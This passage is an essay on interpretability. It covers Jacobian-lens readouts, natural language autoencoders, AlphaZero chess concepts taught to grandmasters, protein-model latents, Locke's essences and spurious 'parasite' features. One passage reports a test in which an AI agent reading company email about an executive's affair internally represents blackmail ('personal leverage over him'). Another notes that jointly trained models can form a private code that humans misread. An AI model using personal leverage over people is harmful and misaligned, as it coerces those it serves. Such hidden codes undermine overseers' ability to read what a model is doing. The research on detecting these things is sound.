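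The restriction to single tokens hides some familiar concepts too. "Blackmail" shows up in the lens only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To get directions for whole words, the researchers collected texts that stopped just before each of about 12,700 common words and averaged the activations at the stopping point, with a correction for how activations vary in general. These directions let them read and swap concepts several tokens long about as well as short ones. But a researcher has to list the words in advance, so this method also can't return a concept nobody thought to list.

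Numbers are an unresolved case. Swapping one country for another changed facts such as the capital in 42 of 48 trials, but ordinary-strength swaps between number words never worked. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them along directions that don't match the number words.

Sometimes the lens's top words make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether the cause is noise from the averaging, a concept without a single-token name, or something meaningful that they fail to recognize. If a model has concepts that people have no words for, these readouts are a natural place to look for them, but a researcher would still have to show that the model uses whatever produced the words.

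### Outside views

Anthropic invited other researchers to comment on the work, and their replies appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports there that he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and regards the J-space as an approximation of it.

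Nanda also suggests why this memory should line up with words. If many parts of a model use the concept "basketball", it is efficient for them to share one direction. One common use of the concept is to say the word, so the shared direction tends to align with whatever makes the word more likely. But if only one part of the model produces a concept and only one other part reads it, they need no shared direction, and the lens could easily miss it. On this account, the lens is biased towards concepts with many uses, and could miss a specialized concept even if people have a name for it.

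Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to give many false positives. In one of his preliminary findings, Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's readouts on ambiguous sentences and seemed to affect how it processed them. The label looks odd, but a person can understand the concept once someone translates it.

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In their part of the commentary, Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels with the J-space, but they also recall earlier evidence that a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had done so. People studying a model from outside were able to describe Lindsey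 and others' unit for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50, so a model's failure to describe a feature is weak evidence that nobody can.

The J-space may also consist of words only because the researchers searched for it with words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the real workspace may contain more. Alternatively, models may tend to use representations close to words because they can only output words. If so, a model that also generates pictures might develop a visual component, and researchers could test this explanation by looking for one.

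### Translating activations into sentences

Other methods produce free text instead of a list of tokens. A researcher can insert an activation into a prompt and let the same model interpret it, or train a model to answer questions about activations. A third method, the natural language autoencoder, trains one model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

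The quality of the match is the share of variation that the rebuilt activation accounts for:

share = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ the rebuilt version and h̄ the average activation. If h − h̄ is (3, 4) and ĥ − h̄ is (3, 0), the squared error is 16 and the original squared length is 25, so the text has preserved 1 − 16/25, or 36 per cent. This test is stricter than the usual scores for descriptions because it covers the whole activation, including parts no one thought to ask about.

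A good match doesn't mean that the text is true or that people can understand it. Because the two models learn together, they can develop a private code. The first might write "meadow" whenever the input is French, and the second would learn to turn that word back into the French direction. This would restore the activation, but a person reading the text would think of grass. Gurnee and colleagues warn that joint training makes such ungrounded statements more likely. A researcher could check for a code by paraphrasing the text before the second model reads it. If "a grassy field" no longer restores the French direction, the information was in the choice of word rather than its ordinary meaning.

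Gurnee and colleagues' variant, the oracle lens, makes a private code harder to develop. They first train a model to turn phrases into directions, using directions obtained from texts in which the phrase comes next. They then freeze that model and train another, the oracle, to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation. In one test, an AI agent with access to a company's email reads about an executive's affair. The oracle produced "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him" from the activation at an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off, whereas the Jacobian lens could show blackmail only as "black".

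On average, the phrases accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in Haiku 4.5's activations, after rescaling to even out strong and weak directions. Because of the rescaling and the different model, this figure isn't comparable with the Jacobian lens's 10 per cent. Natural language autoencoders rebuild activations considerably better, but with a greater risk of invented content.

The missing 69 per cent doesn't measure how much of the model's activity language fails to express. In the published examples, the oracle had only ten phrases of four tokens each. It might have missed a nameable property because it had no room for it or hadn't learned to detect it. The frozen model may also have turned an accurate phrase into the wrong direction, and some of the activation may not be a sum of phrase directions. To argue that something is inexpressible, a researcher would have to show that the same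 part of the activation is still missing with longer texts and better translators, and that changing that part changes the model's behaviour.

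## Can people learn a concept first found in a model?

People can learn some things from examples, such as a friend's voice, even though nobody can describe them. A concept found in a model might be similar. If so, a researcher could show people examples without describing the concept, then test whether they can apply it to new cases. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this with chess. People have studied the game for so long that it is fairly clear what they know about it, and programs have outplayed the best human players since the 1990s.

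Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) hoped to find something like move 37, AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they cite it as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. But a single move is weak evidence of a concept, because a program could find it by calculation alone, by combining familiar ideas in a new way, or by using an idea that people lack, and the move would look the same in all three cases. Schut and colleagues set the first possibility aside and count the other two as superhuman knowledge. To find a concept, they needed something that recurs in many positions and that a player can apply from one to the next.

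### A concept as something that can be passed on

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Their practical test is whether a person or another model can learn the concept and use it on new problems. The definition doesn't require a word or a description, but it excludes anything AlphaZero uses that can't be taught to a person or another model.

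AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a network, which estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, with a search that tries sequences of moves and replies. Each search ends with a line of play that AlphaZero selects and others it rejects. If it selects a line because of some concept, something in the network's activations should be stronger along that line than along a rejected one.

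Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected line. The method looks for the vector v that makes

‖v‖₁ as small as possible, with v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small favours vectors with few nonzero entries. The all-zero vector also satisfies the inequality as written, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides.

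Suppose a layer has only three numbers and the required gap is 1. Subtracting the rejected line's activation from the chosen line's gives (1, 2, −1) after the first move and (−1, 2, 1) after the second. Only the second number is higher along the chosen line both times. The smallest vector that meets the requirement is (0, ½, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 after each move.

Sometimes AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and the researchers then reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

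Like a linear probe, this method finds only concepts that lie along a single direction. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption and accept that they may miss other concepts. They also look for only one concept behind each plan, although a plan may have several.

A bigger difficulty is that many different vectors will fit, because each layer the researchers searched has 16,384 numbers and one pair of lines provides only a handful of comparisons. They narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the search. They still expected many of the resulting vectors to represent known concepts or to apply to just one position, so most of the work is deciding which vectors to discard.

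### From candidates to concepts

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it was never trained on human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The researchers call the deeper representations alien, but the lower accuracy shows only that the concepts they tested are harder to read there.

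Schut and colleagues also concentrated on late layers. They started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, so the difference between them is something AlphaZero learned late in training.

Next, they tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Choosing students this way removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts, so most of that reduction seems to come from requiring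 a student that doesn't already know the concept, rather than from students failing to learn it.

After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, the remaining students reached a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students trained on prototypes also outperformed them on random positions, so some of what they learned was evidently useful in chess generally and not specific to one concept.

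The last filter was for novelty. The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, ran both through AlphaZero's network, and worked out the main directions along which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

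If v is (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the human direction leaves a squared error of 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k tested, which removed 27.1 per cent of the candidates left after the first filter. Together the two filters kept about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

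The same comparison had guided the choice of layers. In layer 19, activations from human games spanned 7,857 dimensions and those from AlphaZero's games 8,269. In layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. The raw board positions spanned nearly the same number of dimensions in both sets (730 and 728), so the difference did not arise simply because AlphaZero's games were more varied.

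This is reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games mostly lack, but weaker evidence that people lack the concept. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, and they depend on which positions players reach, not on what players know. A grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it. The filters also don't test whether AlphaZero uses the vector, which would require an intervention along v.

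### A bishop that goes the long way round

The grandmaster who saw one prototype moved White's bishop to e3, which develops the piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

Four moves after the bishop first moved, White lets Black take the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White then keeps developing pieces. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but White would be losing without that pawn.

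Provoking a weakness and giving up a queen are both old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against the principles people play by. They suggest that people have learned which ideas belong in which kinds of position and so don't consider the others, while AlphaZero formed its own associations. On this account, AlphaZero's advantage comes partly from when it uses a concept. Such a combination is less foreign than a concept made of wholly unfamiliar parts, but a player who doesn't know it still won't find the move.

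In another prototype of the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by placing pieces better. They acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two examples have in common. Their description fits many good chess moves, so someone who had only the description would struggle to identify the positions where the concept applies.

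They also drew a graph connecting the new concept to ones that already have labels. It was linked to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and to "recapture". These links show what the concept tends to occur with, which may help someone start to describe it, but they are not a description.

### Four champions and 13 concepts

In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the concepts. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuation, and in the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, and set a fixed time limit for learning because the players had little time to spare.

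An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The grandmaster who had the concept behind the bishop puzzle went from zero correct answers out of four to two.

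Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice 0.32, but that is a much less impressive result, and the calculation is valid only if 13 concepts spread over four people count as 13 independent trials. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

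Even if the gain is real, it has more than one possible explanation. The players couldn't have memorized the answers, because the final puzzles were new. But they might have learned that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles, and looked harder for a quiet or strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players this strong look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is true, but the players still missed three quarters of the puzzles the first time.

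The way the grandmasters studied makes this explanation more likely, because nobody told them which puzzles belonged to which concept. A player with three concepts saw 12 solved puzzles and would have had to work out alone that they fell into three groups of four. It would be easier to form one general impression of how AlphaZero plays. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", which suggests that they appreciated the moves but not that they had sorted them into groups.

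A comparison group for the grandmasters would help. The researchers describe none, although they had one for the networks, some of which studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. With more players, half could study concept A and half concept B, and everyone could be tested on both. If each half improved mainly on the concept it had studied, the players would have learned something specific. Equal improvement on both would point to a better general sense of AlphaZero's style. A harder test would include positions that resemble the prototypes but where applying the concept would be a mistake, since a player who had only learned to distrust obvious moves would get those positions wrong.

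If the players did learn individual concepts, they learned them from examples, even though nobody has managed to describe those concepts well. That would count against the view that interpretability tools find only what people can describe. The method was unlikely to find a concept that people can't learn, because it discards any that a second network can't learn. Schut and colleagues think a truly new concept may need a new word, but they avoided the problem by using puzzles to teach the concepts.

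### Features missing from the databases

Scientific models allow a different kind of test, because biologists can check in a laboratory whether a pattern means anything. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. Ordinary language has few words for patterns in these chains, but biologists keep databases of the patterns they understand, so a researcher can check whether anyone has recorded the property that activates a latent.

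The share of latents with a known meaning depends heavily on who does the labelling. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for the protein model ESMC in which AI agents based on GPT-5 wrote a biological description for all 16,384 latents. They assigned 2,984 to binding sites for other molecules and 3,096 to structural motifs. By this count, none of the latents was nameless. But the agents had to describe every latent in terms of existing biology, and their descriptions could be wrong even when fluent.

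*RumiFold* (2026), which trains a language model to fold proteins, applies a stricter rule. It compares latents with thousands of entries in Swiss-Prot, a protein database, across 100,000 proteins. In one autoencoder, 13.7 per cent of the latents that were ever active matched an entry well enough to receive a label. The figure was 21.3 per cent for an autoencoder trained on activations from the ESM-C family and 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. The untrained dictionary's low score suggests that most of the matches are not due to chance.

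Some of the other 86.3 per cent may stand for well-known things, because Swiss-Prot is incomplete and a missing entry counted as a negative. If a latent responded to 100 real binding sites and the database listed only 40 of them, the latent would appear to be wrong 60 times. Other unlabelled latents may be noise or mixtures rather than discoveries. *RumiFold* reports no tests of what removing or adding a latent does.

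In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) looked for motifs, short patterns that give part of a protein its function. Finding one in the laboratory is slow, and the main database they used contains only about 350. They trained an autoencoder with an extra loss term that encourages a latent to respond to neighbouring amino acids together. Of its 40,960 latents, 6,421 responded to coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, and 146 closely matched at least one of the 270 known motifs they tested.

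For each of these latents, researchers tabulated how often each amino acid occurs at each of five positions. Two latents respond to a pattern that biologists would write as RRHRR, where each letter stands for an amino acid. Each table describes its latent, because it helps predict where the latent will respond, but perhaps nobody knows what the pattern does in a living cell. The chess concept was different, because people could apply it without being able to describe it.

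Hou and colleagues compared their latents with laboratory measurements. Other researchers had changed amino acids in 412 protein domains, which are sections that fold on their own, and measured how stable each one remained. Hou and colleagues used 70 per cent of the domains to select the 1,404 latents that best predicted stability. On the remaining domains, which had little in common with the first group, predictions based on those latents had a typical correlation of 0.61 with the measurements. The original model's correlation was about 0.43 across all the domains.

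This tests the latents on data that weren't used to select them. But some of the improvement comes from selecting with stability measurements, which the original model lacked. The result also covers 1,404 latents together, so it doesn't confirm that any one unannotated latent reflects an unknown property. Hou and colleagues also used the latents to design more stable proteins, but they evaluated those designs only by computer.

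*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to naming individual discoveries. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and some withstand heat better than others. Latents associated with high melting temperatures corresponded to known stabilizers, such as the chemical bonds that hold the chain together, and to positions in the chain that nobody had connected with stability. The researchers interpreted the latents by hand and call the new positions candidates. A laboratory could test a candidate by replacing the amino acid at that position and measuring the melting temperature again. Each candidate is easy to describe as a position in the chain and its effect on stability.

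Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, examined how Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers noticed that the lengths of the fragments mattered and trained a simple model on those lengths alone. The simple model reached an AUC of 0.78 in a pilot study. Goodfire calls fragment patterns a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's.

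Training the simple model was a good idea because its result doesn't depend on reading the large model's activations correctly. But the company was still testing its own hypothesis, and the trade publication GEN repeats the claim without adding an independent test. Prima Mente is following patients over time and extending its work to other kinds of data. Another group could try the same simple model on blood samples from a different hospital.

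If the finding holds up, it will be useful to doctors, but it won't be an example of a concept that people had no name for. Fragment length already had an ordinary name and anyone could measure it; only its connection with the disease was new.

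## Do perceived properties reveal a thing's real constitution?

A researcher who labels a latent from the examples that activate it has to rely on how they look to her. The English philosopher John Locke thought that people sort everything in nature this way, by the qualities they perceive, and that their sorting doesn't reveal what things are like inside.

Locke observes in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that everything that exists is a particular thing, yet most words are general. The word "gold" covers countless lumps. Locke asks what makes the word apply to a given lump, and his answer separates two meanings of "essence".

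The nominal essence of gold is the idea people attach to the word, such as the idea of a yellow, heavy, malleable metal that dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Whatever fits the idea counts as gold. The real essence of gold is its inner constitution, an arrangement of particles too small to see that makes it yellow and heavy. Locke thought nobody knew this constitution. He compared people who study nature to a countryman looking at the famous clock in Strasbourg, who sees the figures move but knows nothing of the wheels inside.

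Perceived qualities can also be unlike their causes. Locke calls solidity, size, shape, number and motion primary qualities, because bodies have them whether or not anyone perceives them. He calls colours, tastes and smells secondary qualities, which are only powers to produce sensations in people. On his account, the particles of gold aren't yellow. "Yellow" describes their effect on the human eye, so a definition of gold that includes yellowness partly describes human perception.

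### Who makes the kinds?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* explains that the Scholastics, medieval philosophers who followed Aristotle, thought the same immaterial form made a lump belong to the kind gold and made it yellow and heavy. On this view, its colour and weight were good clues to its kind. Locke held instead that the inner constitution causes the qualities, while only the idea in people's minds determines what counts as gold.

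Locke argued that if nature cast everything in a fixed set of moulds, each thing should clearly belong to one kind or another. He pointed to malformed animals as borderline cases, and to chemists who failed to find in one piece of sulphur the qualities they had found in another. He argued that two pieces of sulphur with the same real essence should have the same properties, just as all circles have the same geometrical properties.

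Locke also argued that things resemble each other in so many ways that someone has to choose which resemblances matter. Gold, for example, is heavy like lead and yellow like butter. He imagined a body with every quality of gold except malleability. It would be gold only to people whose idea of gold doesn't include malleability.

A Scholastic could have resisted these arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a form might fail to shape unsuitable matter, much as nobody can build a good ship out of stone, and this would explain malformed animals. A form might also guide people towards the right similarities. The encyclopedia suggests reading Locke's arguments as a challenge to show that nature comes already sorted, rather than as a refutation.

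Locke calls kinds "the workmanship of the understanding", but he thinks nature limits how people sort things. He grants that nature makes many things alike, especially animals and plants that grow from seed. He says nobody combines the voice of a sheep with the shape of a horse. People combine qualities that they find together, and they decide how many of those qualities to include.

Scholars disagree about whether Locke believed in kinds that exist regardless of how people sort things. He wrote that things that share many perceptible qualities are "probably" alike inside too, and he told a correspondent that he had never denied there were birds in nature. Allison Kuklok argues in *The Univocity of Real Essence in Locke* that he attacks only the presumption that existing names follow real essences, not the existence of real kinds. Nauta (2025), in *Locke and Natural Kinds*, replies that after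 the remark about inner likeness, Locke repeats that people do the sorting. For Nauta, a "natural kind" in Locke's sense of "kind" is a contradiction in terms. Wörner (2023), in *Wholly Useless and Unserviceable to Knowledge*, finds a practical objection in Locke that doesn't depend on this dispute. Even if real essences fixed the kinds and words could refer to them, nobody could use them to sort anything, because nobody knows what they are.

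That objection would not apply if people could see inside things, and Locke gives an example in which someone can. A watchmaker knows that some watches have four wheels and others five, and that some have a spiral spring where others have hog's bristles. According to Nauta, the watchmaker still has to decide which differences make a new kind of watch, and seeing gold's particles would likewise give people more similarities and differences to choose from. Kuklok reads Locke more narrowly, as claiming only that hidden differences are irrelevant to kinds people have already marked out by outward qualities.

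### Names for things that nobody understands yet

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in 1704 but published only in 1765. He agreed that people can't define a kind by something unknown to them, but thought that outward features could stand in for it. When he thinks of a body that is yellow, melts and withstands cupellation (a furnace test that separates gold from base metals), he thinks of one whose hidden nature shows through those features, "at least confusedly".

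For Leibniz, a definition by outward features is a conjecture about an inner nature, and later tests can correct it. If someone counterfeited gold so well that it passed every known test, assayers might find a new test that distinguished it from real gold. People who had accepted the counterfeit would then have been wrong all along. On Locke's account, the counterfeit had been gold by their definition, and they would merely have changed the definition.

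In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how a word can refer to a nature that nobody has identified, which Leibniz had not done in detail. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke proposes that people fix what "gold" refers to by pointing to samples, so that gold is whatever most of the samples are made of. Chemists later discovered that this is the element with atomic number 79. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks much like gold but was never gold. If gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, the samples would still be gold.

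Putnam's best-known example, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, is a distant planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. In 1750 nobody on Earth could have distinguished that liquid from water. Putnam holds that it still wasn't what English speakers meant by "water", because their word already referred to the stuff in their own rivers, whatever its chemical make-up turned out to be. If he is right, Locke was wrong to think that a word for a kind can stand only for an idea in the speaker's mind.

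But pointing at a sample doesn't settle which kind someone is naming, since a wedding ring is a sample of gold, of metal and of jewellery. Putnam says that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in important respects, and that importance depends on people's interests. He also discusses jade, a name that covers two minerals with different structures. Locke's question about which similarities count therefore still applies, now to similarities in inner structure.

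### Believing in what nobody can see

A word can refer to something hidden only if the hidden thing exists. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that science doesn't require believing that such things exist. He thinks a theory is good enough to accept if everything it implies about observable things is true. Electrons may exist, but a physicist can use the theory of electrons without believing in them. Van Fraassen counts something as observable if people would see it with their own eyes under the right circumstances. Electrons aren't observable in this sense, but the moons of Jupiter are, because an astronaut could fly there and look.

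Putnam had given the standard argument on the other side, the no-miracles argument. If scientific theories weren't at least roughly true, their successful predictions would be a miracle. Van Fraassen answers with a comparison to evolution. Scientists drop theories that fail, so it isn't surprising that the surviving ones succeed.

Ian Hacking relies on what experimenters do rather than on the success of theories. *Representing and Intervening* (1983) describes physicists who looked for quarks by measuring the electric charge on a small niobium ball, which they sprayed with electrons or positrons to change its charge. Hacking thinks that people who can use electrons to study something else have the best possible reason to believe electrons exist, even if their theory of electrons later changes.

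He makes a related point about microscopes. Certain tiny bodies in blood platelets appear in the same arrangement under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments depend on unrelated physical processes, so it would be a strange coincidence if both produced the same false image.

### A clock with its case open

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws part of the comparison between this debate and neural networks. It describes features as unseen entities that researchers posit to explain what they can see, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. The comparison between labels and Locke's nominal essences goes beyond the paper.

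A label such as "words beginning with S" is like a nominal essence, because it names one thing a set of examples has in common. The weights and activations are like the real essence, because they produce the behaviour that the label describes. The difficulties Locke raised also apply to labels. Forty passages that activate a latent have many properties in common, and the describer has to choose one. Examples that fit the same label can also differ in their effects. One latent responded to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state", much as Locke's chemists found that one sample of sulphur could lack qualities they had found in another.

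Locke's secondary qualities also have a counterpart in neural networks. A pattern of pixels that fools only one network is a power to produce an effect in that network, as yellow is a power to produce an effect in people. The pattern is real, but a description of it has to mention the network as well as the picture.

Kripke and Putnam's account of reference fits networks well. A researcher can refer to "whatever in these x-rays lets the network predict race" before anyone can describe it, and can be wrong about what it is, as Leibniz's assayers could be wrong about gold. The phrase may also cover several unrelated cues, as "jade" covers two different minerals.

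The comparison with Locke fails in one important way, because nothing in a network is hidden the way he thought the particles of gold were. Anyone with the weights can read them all, compute every activation exactly and change any number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to being a physicist who could see every subatomic particle with the naked eye and move each atom at will. The interpretability researcher has an exact list of the parts, which Locke's countryman lacks because he sees only the outside of the clock.

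Locke thought that real and nominal essence coincide in mathematics. A triangle is a space enclosed by three lines, which is both what the word means and the source of the figure's other properties. A network is more like a triangle than a lump of gold in this respect, because its weights and the rules for using them define it completely, and every output follows from them. But a person who reads all eight billion weights of a model will not learn from them whether it distinguishes French from English, because she has access to its whole constitution but lacks a description of it at a useful level.

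So the watchmaker is a better model for interpretability than the countryman. If Nauta reads Locke correctly, complete knowledge of the parts doesn't settle how to group them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about explanations of networks. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser explanation than someone who must guarantee its safety. The tools also bring in assumptions. A researcher who chooses a TopK autoencoder, for instance, assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. Autoencoders trained from different seeds learn partly different latents, so at least some of the divisions they draw must come from the method.

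A feature is a proposed part of a mechanism, not a kind in Locke's sense. A watchmaker may decide whether a watch with five wheels is a new kind of watch, but to learn whether a certain wheel drives the hands, he has to test it, for example by holding the wheel still. Similarly, people may reasonably divide a network's activity in more than one way, but any of those divisions can be wrong about what causes what.

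Williams and colleagues think philosophy can help researchers tell real obstacles from artefacts of the scheme they use to explain a model. A latent that nobody can describe could be either, and changing how the model is examined helps to tell which, while looking for a better label doesn't.

Researchers can also decline to say whether features are real. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the usual working definition of a feature, as any meaningful information extractable from activations, commits them to no strong claim about whether hidden factors lie behind the data. Someone who shared van Fraassen's caution could use the word this way, but his reason for caution hardly applies to features. He doubts electrons because nobody could see one, whereas a researcher can print out the strength of any direction. She can't tell from the printout whether the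 model's computation uses that direction as a unit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the no-miracles argument twice to argue for realism about features. Networks predict new data so well, they say, that their representations probably correspond to things in the world. And if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, it probably matches how the network works.

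The argument about the world is the weaker of the two. Training keeps whatever reduces a network's errors, so van Fraassen could give the same answer about networks as he did about theories. Good predictions show that a network has found some regularity in its data. But the networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled pictures also made good predictions, and the regularities they found may be nothing like the objects or properties a scientist would list. The argument about explanations is stronger because it requires interventions, which brings it closer to Hacking's position.

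### Does changing a feature prove that it is real?

To decide whether a pattern of activity represents a property, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

- Information: a probe can predict the property from the activations.
- Use: the model does worse at its task when a researcher removes that information.
- Misrepresentation: when a researcher copies the information into the activation for another input, the model tends to treat that input as if it had the property.

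None of these tests requires a word for the property, as long as we can tell which inputs have it. Latent 4017's own activity could be used to identify those inputs.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test that copies information from one input to another can succeed even when the model doesn't have the feature being tested for. This kind of test looks the most impressive because the researcher makes the model do something on demand. The paper studies distributed alignment search, in which a researcher proposes a variable that the model might be using and trains a map that re-describes the activations in new coordinates. She then swaps one coordinate between two inputs. If the output changes as it would in a program that used the variable, she counts the variable as found.

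The problem arises when one direction separates the inputs and an unrelated direction changes the output. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 3 if the subject is a woman and −3 if it is a man, and later layers don't use it to compute the verb. The second determines the verb, which is "is" if the number is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), so the model continues both with "is".

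Now a researcher reads both activations along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), getting about −2.8 for the man and about 1.4 for the woman. She replaces the man's reading with the woman's, which adds (3, 3) to his activation and turns it into (0, 2). The model then writes "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb only because the researcher's diagonal connects the two, which the model never did. Sutter and colleagues call such a direction a parasite feature.

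They found a suitable linear map for this absurd rule in Pythia 1B, which handles English verbs competently. They also proved that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another reliably steers the output, even if the two directions are at right angles.

Nobody would believe that English verbs depend on gender in this way, so that parasite does little harm. A second parasite is more worrying because it looked plausible. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens, and other researchers had proposed that language models might do the same. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to locate this carried one. In a successful swap, replacing it with the value from a sum with nothing to carry, such as 18 + 11, changes the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

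Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. About 45 per cent of pairs of final digits require carrying, so a model that had lost its only record of the carried one should have made far more mistakes. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model wasn't using those dimensions.

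Harding's tests, taken together, would have caught this spurious feature. The dimensions contain information about carrying, and copying that information changes the answer, but removing it barely affects the model's arithmetic, so the supposed representation of the carried one fails the test of use.

Sutter and colleagues also checked the geometry by moving activations around the two-dimensional space that each map had found and recording how the output changed. For subject-verb agreement, a rule that English does have, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. In the parasitic cases, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other, and the model's ordinary activations all lay in an area where moving them did not change the output.

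This complicates Hacking's argument as it applies to networks, but he had noticed something similar in physics. He argued that experimenters often create the phenomena they study, since some effects occur only in laboratory apparatus. An intervention on a network can likewise create a connection that doesn't occur when the model runs normally. The intervention shows that the model can respond to a direction. That is a fact about the model, but it is different from what the direction does in ordinary use.

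Hacking also required more than making something happen. The physicists knew enough about electrons to study something else with them, and the bodies in the blood platelets appeared under two unrelated instruments. A feature would meet a comparable standard if researchers found the same direction using methods with different assumptions, if removing it damaged the behaviour it was supposed to explain, and if they could use it to predict something about the model that they hadn't used to find the feature.

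These extra checks matter most for a feature that nobody can describe. Sutter and colleagues knew that gender doesn't control English verbs, so they could recognize the first parasite as nonsense before running further tests. The hypothesis about the carried parasite did make sense, so they needed the removal experiment to expose it. A researcher studying an unnamed direction doesn't know what would make sense and has to rely on the experiments alone.

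## Could a model represent what no human language can express?

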